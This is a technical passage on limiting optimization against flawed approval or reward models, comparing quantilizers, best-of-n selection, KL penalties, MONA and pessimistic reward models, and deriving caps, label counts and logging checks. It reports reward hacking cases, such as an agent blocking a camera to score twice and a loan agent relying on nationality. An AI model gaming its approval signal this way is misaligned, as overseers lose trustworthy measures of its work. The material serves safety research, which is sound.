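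The KL penalty can outperform the quantilizer when each must use a single setting across different situations. Suppose half the agent's steps are routine and half are hard. On routine steps, the reference policy takes a good action 99 percent of the time (approval 2, true value 2) and an exploit 1 percent of the time (approval 3, true value −10). On hard steps, it takes a worthless action 99 percent of the time (approval and true value 0) and an excellent one 1 percent of the time (approval and true value 10).

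| Policy | Routine steps | Hard steps | Average true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy ($q=1$ or $n=1$) | 1.88 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | −10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1.68 | 9.96 | 5.82 |

Lowering $q$ or raising $n$ makes the exploit and the excellent action more likely at the same rate. The exploit does 12 points of harm and the excellent action only 10 points of good, so both methods do best when they imitate the reference policy. With the KL penalty, the increase in an action's probability depends on the size of its lead, so the exploit gains little from its one-point lead, while the excellent action's ten-point lead makes it almost certain.

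This advantage holds only while exploits have small leads. A designer who could tell routine steps from hard ones could also set $q$ to 1 on routine steps and 0.01 on hard ones, which would raise the quantilizer's average to 5.94.

### A pilot that looked safe because the agent was weak

Avoiding exploits is reassuring only if the agent can do its task. Heath's pilot with learned approval shows the difficulty. In Camera Dropbox, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid and should push one box into a hole, which ends the game. If it first blocks the camera's view of the hole, it can score twice. In the results released with the MONA paper, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 percent of games, while the MONA agent with exact approval never cheated.

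Heath built five versions of the approval signal: exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified, learned, and learned with calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The learned versions used two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves, one to predict the probability of intended behaviour and the other to predict the probability of cheating. The approval signal was the difference between the two probabilities. Heath also varied the amount of training data, the calibration method, the length of training, and whether the agent optimized over one step or four.

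In the run with no cheating and a success rate of only 11.9 percent, the best learned approver trained on 512 examples, and the agent then trained against it for 1,536 steps. Heath's training runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one random seed. If each training step is one move, 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length games of 50 moves.

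Cheating takes more skill than the intended task in this game, because the agent has to block the camera and then deliver two boxes. If an agent had an independent 12 percent chance of succeeding at each of those three pushes, it would complete the cheat in about 0.2 percent of games, even if the approval model favoured every part of it. An evaluator could easily watch several hundred games without seeing it once.

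Heath's alternative explanation is that the classifiers were too noisy to teach the agent any coherent behaviour, good or bad. Comparing agents with the same training budget, or the same success rate on the intended task, would help distinguish the two explanations. The main comparison is instead between a very short run and two full-length ones, so it provides almost no evidence that learned approval is safe. A very tight limit can similarly mislead a designer by holding the agent to a reference policy too unskilled to exploit anything.

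### Whether the cost is worth paying

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce task performance too much. It discusses quantilizers and "satisficers" (which take the first action above some threshold), and argues that such methods restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The description fits a ratio cap, which treats an excellent program and an equally rare exploit alike.

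Whether the lost performance is acceptable depends on how the agent would perform without the limit. A limit can only lower performance when the agent is maximizing a correct score, but it can greatly improve performance when the score is flawed, as it did when Ackermann and colleagues trained models against a language model judge. The DeepMind paper gives no measurements for quantilizers or satisficers, and it says that most of the approaches it discusses are untested in frontier systems. It names myopic training with approval as the exception, though it predicts that this will also reduce performance somewhat.

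*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful, so developers need a principled limit, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't help developers choose one, because they can't measure a margin from a completely unknown point. With a trusted evaluation, they can estimate the point for a particular model and task, although the estimate may miss a rare exploit.

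Filan suspected that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner saw no clear winner, since both methods have settings that trade safety against performance, and he wanted an empirical comparison.

Simple cases support Lindner's view. Suppose people take an excellent step once in 10,000 tries, and an overseer would recognize its quality. MONA can learn to take it every time, while a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes it at most once in 1,000 tries. Now suppose people take a step 5 percent of the time, and it improves the result only much later, for reasons that no overseer understands. The same quantilizer could take it half the time if it ranks whole attempts by their results, but MONA's training would not favor it.

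Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a KL penalty excludes good policies simply because they are far from the reference policy. Their method, PET, makes the reward model pessimistic instead. It starts with a reward model trained on human comparisons and repeatedly uses best-of-64 selection to find the responses that model scores highest. Training then lowers those scores relative to the scores of reference responses, while a second term keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. This should lower high scores that the data don't support.

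Researchers tested PET by training 1-billion-parameter models to write summaries, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how often these summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

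These results show that a good policy can be very far from the reference. With the pessimistic reward model, adding the penalty lowered the score by 4.8 points. But the best policy without a penalty scored only 0.6 points higher than the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a penalty, so excluding distant policies reduced performance only slightly on this task. With the ordinary reward model, the score fell by 33 points when the penalty was removed.

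PET did better than ordinary training with a KL penalty at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 to 91.8. The model that supplied the preferences also did the scoring. The two methods differ in both the reward model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty itself lowered the score.

PET also permits policies well outside the range it checks. Best-of-64 selection moves at most 3.2 nats from the policy that supplies the candidates, yet the final summarization policy was 114 nats from the reference. The paper's theorem compares PET's result only with other best-of-n policies that the data cover. The pessimistic model remained reliable far outside that range in these experiments, but an agent could still discover an exploit too rare to appear among 64 candidates.

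How a policy moves away from its starting point during training may matter, as well as how far it moves. When Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference policy during training, reward-model scores were roughly in the range of ordinary runs, but true reward was significantly higher.

Designers don't have to choose between pessimism and a KL penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats them as separate controls with separate strengths. Instead of a single score, its reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards $r$, and the pessimistic score is

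$$-\kappa\,\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big]$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ means more pessimism. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals $\mu-\sigma^2/2\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, an exploit with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 drops to −0.5, while a good action with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 drops only to 1.88. Rarity doesn't enter the formula, so a rare but excellent action keeps its score if the model is confident about it. An exploit that the model confidently overrates keeps its score too.

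## Choosing the strength of the limit and checking it

A designer who accepts the drawbacks of a limit still has to choose how strict to make it. With a ratio cap, this is fairly mechanical, because a designer who knows how often the reference policy takes exploits can calculate the cap from an acceptable level of risk.

### From an acceptable risk to a setting

1. State δ, the highest acceptable chance that an episode (one run of a task from start to finish) contains an exploit.
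2. Count $T$, the largest number of steps in an episode.
3. Find an upper bound ε on the reference policy's chance of taking an exploit at any one step.
4. Compute the ratio cap, $C=\delta/(T\varepsilon)$.
5. Convert $C$ into a setting for the chosen method.
6. Test the limited agent on whole episodes.

Under a cap of $C$, the agent takes an exploit at any given step with probability at most $C\varepsilon$. The chance of at least one exploit in $T$ steps is therefore at most the sum over the steps, $TC\varepsilon$. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for $C$ gives the formula in step 4. The bound holds even if one exploit makes another more likely.

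Quantilization and best-of-n convert directly, because earlier sections proved that they multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$ and $n$. The designer sets $q=1/C$ and $n=C$, rounding $q$ up and $n$ down. The KL penalty takes one more step. Its optimum multiplies an action's probability by $e^{A(a)/\beta}/Z$. If approval scores run from $m$ to $m+R$, the numerator is at most $e^{(m+R)/\beta}$, and $Z$, which averages such factors, is at least $e^{m/\beta}$. Therefore

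$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\le e^{R/\beta}\le C\quad\text{whenever}\quad\beta\ge\frac{R}{\ln C}$$

Exact natural-gradient training for a time $t$ gives the same policy as setting β = 1/t, so training should stop by $t=\ln C/R$. If the scores have no fixed range, no finite β is large enough, so the designer has to clip the scores first.

Suppose an episode has 50 steps, the designer will accept a 1 percent chance of an exploit, and the reference policy exploits the approval model on at most 0.00001 of steps. Then $C=0.01/(50\times0.00001)=20$, so $q$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 20. If approval scores range from 0 to 4, β must be at least 4/ln 20, or 1.34.

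The same cap gives very different performance under the three methods. The table uses the four-action example, but the exploit's probability is a hundred times lower, at 0.00001, and the good action's probability is correspondingly higher.

| Policy | Chance of an exploit in 50 steps | Mean true value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0.05% | 0.60 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.05$ | 1.0% | 2.00 |
| Best-of-n, $n=20$ | 1.0% | 1.88 |
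| KL penalty, β = 1.34 | 0.55% | 0.97 |

The KL penalty comes in well under the permitted risk, but it leaves most of the probability on poor and fair actions.

If the reference policy takes an exploit in 0.1 percent of steps, the formula gives $C=0.2$. No policy can satisfy a cap below 1, because its probabilities would add up to less than 1. The reference policy alone has a 4.9 percent chance of taking an exploit in 50 steps, which already exceeds the target, so no setting of any limit will suffice. The designer has to find a better reference policy, block the known exploits, shorten the episodes or accept more risk. Even with δ at 10 percent, $C$ would be only 2.

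### The exploit rate in the situations the agent reaches

The calculation assumes that ε holds in the situations the limited agent gets into. These may differ from the ones in which the designer measured it. At each step,

$$\Pr(\text{exploit})\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit}\mid s)\big]$$

where the average runs over situations $s$ that the agent's own policy $\pi$ produces. Suppose 2 percent of the agent's steps take place after a hasty fix has left tests failing, and there the reference policy's exploit rate is 0.001 instead of 0.00001. The average rate is then about 0.00003, and the cap has to fall from 20 to 6.7.

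The right limit depends on which situations the agent reaches, and the limit itself affects those situations, so a designer can set it in stages. The agent first runs in a sandbox under a tight cap, perhaps 2. The designer collects the situations it reaches, samples actions from the reference policy in them without executing any, and labels those actions using the trusted evaluation. If the new estimate of ε allows a looser cap, the designer loosens it a little and repeats the process.

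### How many labels a small exploit rate takes

If the true exploit rate is ε, then $N$ independent labels will all come back clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below ε, the designer needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

$$N\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.00001, this requires about 300,000 trusted labels with no exploits among them. With one exploit, the same claim requires about 474,000 labels, and with two, about 630,000. The labels also have to come from many different situations. A thousand actions from each of 300 situations would reveal little about a kind of situation that arises once in a thousand steps.

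Putting $\varepsilon=3/N$ into the formula for the cap gives $C=\delta N/3T$. With $\delta$ at 1 percent and 50 steps, each unit of $C$ requires 15,000 clean labels. The first 15,000 give $C=1$, which only justifies running the reference policy. If reviewers recognize only half of all exploits, the number of labels required doubles.

Few projects can collect 300,000 expert judgements of single actions. Testing the limited agent directly, the last step of the procedure, takes far fewer. If 300 independent episodes contain no exploit, the chance of one per episode is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. At 50 steps per episode, the test needs 15,000 labels, a twentieth as many. But the result covers only the agent that was tested, and the designer has to run that agent before knowing whether it is safe. The larger set of labels covers every policy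 that respects the cap, so it takes no more labelling than direct testing once a project expects to test about twenty versions.

### Letting the data set the cap

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this. The user sets a tolerance α for the average loss, where a loss might be 1 for breaking a constraint and 0 otherwise. The method needs labelled actions from a safe policy that already meets the tolerance, and a second policy optimized in any way. It caps the optimized policy's probability for each action at $C$ times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

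To choose $C$, the code starts near the safe policy and loosens the cap in small steps. At each value, it estimates the loss by weighting every labelled action by how much more likely the capped policy makes it. It also adds one imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to allow for what the sample missed. The code stops at the first value whose estimate exceeds α and keeps the previous one. If it instead estimated the loss at every cap and took the loosest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose estimate was low by luck.

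In one experiment, a model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic task that imitates molecular design. More than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the constraint when there was no cap. The cap let Prinster and colleagues set the violation rate through the tolerance α. Values of α above 0.6 also improved the best result slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

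Those are very loose tolerances by the standards of rare exploits. The guarantee, for losses between 0 and $B$, is

$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\eta$$

where η measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one labelled action replaces another. With α = 0.2, an η of 1 percent hardly matters. The example above allows an exploit at only 0.0002 of steps, and there the same η would raise the guaranteed limit to about 1 percent of steps, fifty times the tolerance. The method seems better suited to frequent, moderate failures.

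Rescaling can also push an action's probability above $C$ times its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the optimized policy takes the exploit 99 percent of the time, the reference policy takes it 0.1 percent of the time, and the cap is 20. Clipping cuts the exploit to 2 percent and leaves the other actions with a total of 1 percent, so after rescaling the exploit has a probability of two thirds. Prinster and colleagues' calibration accounts for this because it uses the rescaled probabilities. A designer who takes $C$ from the budget formula should instead distribute the probability removed by clipping according to the reference policy, as the run-time check for quantilizers does. In this example, the exploit would then have a probability of about 2.1 percent.

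### Tuning for the best average

Many designers care more about average results than about a rare failure, and they can use trusted labels to tune for that directly. A good example is SLOP (for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool"), the extension of HedgeTune that Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories published in May 2026. It puts a weight on the reference policy as well as on each scorer $s_i$:

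$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{w_1}\,e^{\,w_2s_2(a)+w_3s_3(a)+\cdots}$$

With one approval model and $w_1=1$, this is the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta=1/w_2$, so choosing $w_2$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The tuning code draws candidates from the reference policy in a set of sample situations and records each candidate's trusted score and its score from every scorer. It then calculates the probability that soft selection with the current weights would pick each candidate, and uses those probabilities to average the trusted scores. It adjusts the weights to raise this average, without needing new samples or labels. The experiments used 500 of these adjustments.

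The main experiment used 200 school mathematics problems as its sample situations, with up to 200 candidate solutions each. This required up to 40,000 trusted scores, but they were easy to produce because a program could compare each solution with the problem's known answer. An agent's intermediate steps rarely have known answers, so each score would require a separate judgement.

Each of four small language models was used in turn as the reference policy. The same four models also scored the solutions, each using the average log-probability it assigned to a solution's tokens. The table shows the percentage of 1,119 other problems solved, averaged over different numbers of candidates. The best-of-n column shows the strongest of several best-of-n rules, chosen after the results were known.

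| Reference policy | Alone | Best-of-n | SLOP, soft selection | SLOP, top candidate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting among candidates at all. Tuning the weights adds one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest.

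In a second experiment, more relevant to faulty approval, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial scorer whose error rate they controlled. Once the scorer was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, tuning with non-negative weights gave it a weight of zero and used only the model's own answers. So 200 labelled questions were enough to detect a useless scorer, but its errors were common enough to show up in any sample of that size.

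A designer without trusted labels can tune the limit using a warning signal for reward hacking, though the result depends on how accurate the signal is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used its reward-hacking detector to choose how strongly the reward model compressed its inputs. With the compression setting below 0.1, the detector's signal rose sharply late in training. This did not happen at 0.1 or above, so the researchers chose 0.1 to avoid discarding useful information through stronger compression.

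### When the average is the wrong target

A rare disaster lowers an average only slightly. In the example with the rarer exploit, the mean true value of best-of-n peaks at 1.99 when $n=64$, compared with 1.88 at $n=20$. But at $n=64$, a 50-step episode has a 3.1 percent chance of containing an exploit, three times what the designer was willing to accept.

The designer could fix this by giving the exploit a much lower true value. For the average to favour $n=20$, the exploit would have to be about 1,280 points worse than a good action, when a good action is only 1 point better than a fair one. But then the measured average would depend almost entirely on whether the sample happened to include an exploit. A set of 40,000 candidates has only a one in three chance of including an exploit with a probability of 0.00001. If it includes none, nothing in the data limits the weight on approval, which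 is the weakness HedgeTune has too. (Wang and colleagues note that the best weights can be infinite even in harmless cases, and they offer a small penalty on large weights to prevent this.)

The average is a sensible target when mistakes are frequent, reversible and about as bad as successes are good, as with a tool that drafts answers for someone to check. If one mistake can delete a database or leak a password, the designer should first fix the cap from δ, then tune for the average only within that cap. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the trusted scores for this tuning can come from a larger reward model that would take too much compute to run all the time, since the calibration happens only once.

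### Combining limits

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a limit on how far the policy moves works best with a bounded reward, because an unreliable score stays unreliable under weaker optimization, and very strong optimization will still exploit a reshaped score. The formula for β supports combining the two, since clipping approval at 2 halves $R$ and so lowers the β that guarantees a cap of 20 from 1.34 to 0.67. In the example, mean true value rises from 0.97 to 1.35, and the chance of an exploit per episode falls from 0.55 to 0.23 percent.

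Limits that act one after another multiply, as repeated rounds of best-of-n selection do, so together they must fit under one total cap. If training is allowed to make an action up to five times as likely, a total cap of 20 leaves room for best-of-4 at run time. Limits that act on the same policy at the same time, such as a KL limit and a ratio check, don't multiply, and the tighter one applies.

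### Searching for exploits on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare exploits. It is faster to train a copy of the agent against the approval model in a sandbox, with no limit on optimization, and use the trusted evaluation to check what the copy learns to do. For each exploit found, the designer computes its probability under the reference policy, adding up the probabilities of as many rewordings as possible.

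The combined probability of the exploits found so far gives a lower bound on ε, whereas clean labels give an upper bound. If that probability is 0.0001 per step, the cap in the 50-step example can't be more than 2, however many random labels came back clean. If it is one in a billion, a cap of 20 is low enough to handle those exploits. A search that finds nothing proves little, since another run might search elsewhere.

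The designer can then train the approval model on the exploits. The survey describes schemes that do this continually, in which the policy and the reward model take turns finding and repairing errors. It warns that the two can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt only to each other, so the process still needs preference data from people. Exploits used for repairs can't also serve as a test, so the designer should keep some back.

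### Logging the largest log-ratios

Quantilization and best-of-n at run time stay within the cap by construction, so the log only needs to include the number of candidates and retries. A trained policy needs closer monitoring. For each action, the code can record the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, summed over the step's tokens, and send the actions with the largest values to the trusted evaluation.

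The average log-ratio can miss a rare exploit that has become much more common, as earlier examples showed, but the largest log-ratios reveal it. If training raises an exploit from 0.001 percent to 1 percent of actions, each of those actions has a log-ratio of 6.9, above the 3.0 allowed by a cap of 20 on the probability ratio.

In long steps, harmless changes can also produce large values. If training makes each of 500 tokens 1 percent more likely, the sum is 5.0. The designer can reduce this noise by logging the part that takes an action, such as a command or a tool call, separately from the text around it.

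By the same arithmetic, strict caps are very hard to meet through training. The summarization policy that Xu and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty had an average KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy, so it must make some responses at least 9,900 times as likely as the reference policy does. The budget calculation is much more practical for selection at run time, while for a heavily trained policy the designer has to rely mostly on direct tests and the log.

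### When to set the limit again

A new reference policy has its own exploit rate, so the old labels no longer establish ε. The designer can still use them if the new policy makes no action more than $c$ times as likely as the old one did. In that case the new exploit rate is at most $c\varepsilon$, and the cap shrinks by a factor of $c$.

A new approval model changes which bad actions score highly enough to count as exploits. The trusted labels remain valid because they describe the actions, not the scores, so a designer who kept the labelled actions can easily rescore them. If ε already includes every action the designer would reject, whatever its score, $C$ doesn't change. But β depends on the range of the new scores, and the designer has to retune any setting that was tuned for the best average. Training the approval model on more data justifies only slightly more optimization pressure,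 because Aouad and colleagues found that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Longer episodes lower $C$ in proportion. New kinds of tasks require new labels, and Prinster and colleagues likewise advise recalibrating when the mix of situations starts to change.

### The objection that distance is not danger

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone can set these limits well. In Appendix A of the MONA paper, they argue that a policy's distance from its starting point has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise or how surprising it is. They add that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to judge, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking when it happens. They think quantilizers have the same problem, because the allowable quantile and the right distribution to sample from are hard to choose.

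The critics are right that an agent's divergence from its reference policy doesn't measure danger. A coding agent's reference policy might delete a directory once in 200 steps, so an agent that does so slightly more often has barely diverged. An agent that starts writing its comments in verse has diverged by dozens of nats without doing any harm. The budget calculation doesn't assume that divergence tracks danger, since danger enters only through ε. But this makes the second half of the objection more serious, because reviewers who can't recognize an exploit will report none in 300,000 labels even if there are some.

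To check whether reviewers notice exploits, the designer can mix known bad actions into their batches and count how many they catch. If they catch all of 59, the designer can be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 95 percent of such actions. The designer can also plant an error in the approval model, such as a large bonus for one odd but harmless phrase, and measure how common the phrase becomes under the limit. A program can count the phrase, so no one has to judge the outputs. This tests the training code as well as the theory. Both methods are limited because people can plant only what they can think of, and optimization may find exploits that are much harder to spot.

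Tasks with a hidden ground truth avoid some of this, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In the coding task, hidden tests revealed the bad programs even if nobody noticed the trick. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time, so an agent that did too well had to be using nationality. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The performance of the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The monitor that read the agent's summaries had raised almost no alarms. A designer could tune β or $q$ on tasks like these and use the same setting on tasks without a ground truth, but the exploit rate may differ there.

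Worst-case caps don't require detecting harms, since their bound also covers harms that nobody discovers. Under a cap of 2, a designer who already accepts the reference policy's unknown risk at each step only has to decide whether to accept up to twice that risk. Prinster and colleagues similarly let any baseline with an acceptable risk serve as the safe policy. But a cap this tight permits little improvement. In the example, best-of-2 has a mean true value of only 0.94.

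These replies are fairly convincing for agents whose mistakes are eventually discovered through a failed test, a complaint or a later audit. They are less convincing for exploits that would never be discovered, because planted errors and hidden tests provide little evidence about them and the cap multiplies a risk that nobody has measured.

For single-step exploits, Farquhar and colleagues advise shrinking each step until the overseer can evaluate it accurately. This makes exploits easier to recognize, but splitting 50 steps into 200 keeps $C$ at 20 only if the exploit rate per step falls to a quarter of its earlier value. Confirming that lower rate takes 1.2 million clean labels instead of 300,000, though each label is easier to give.
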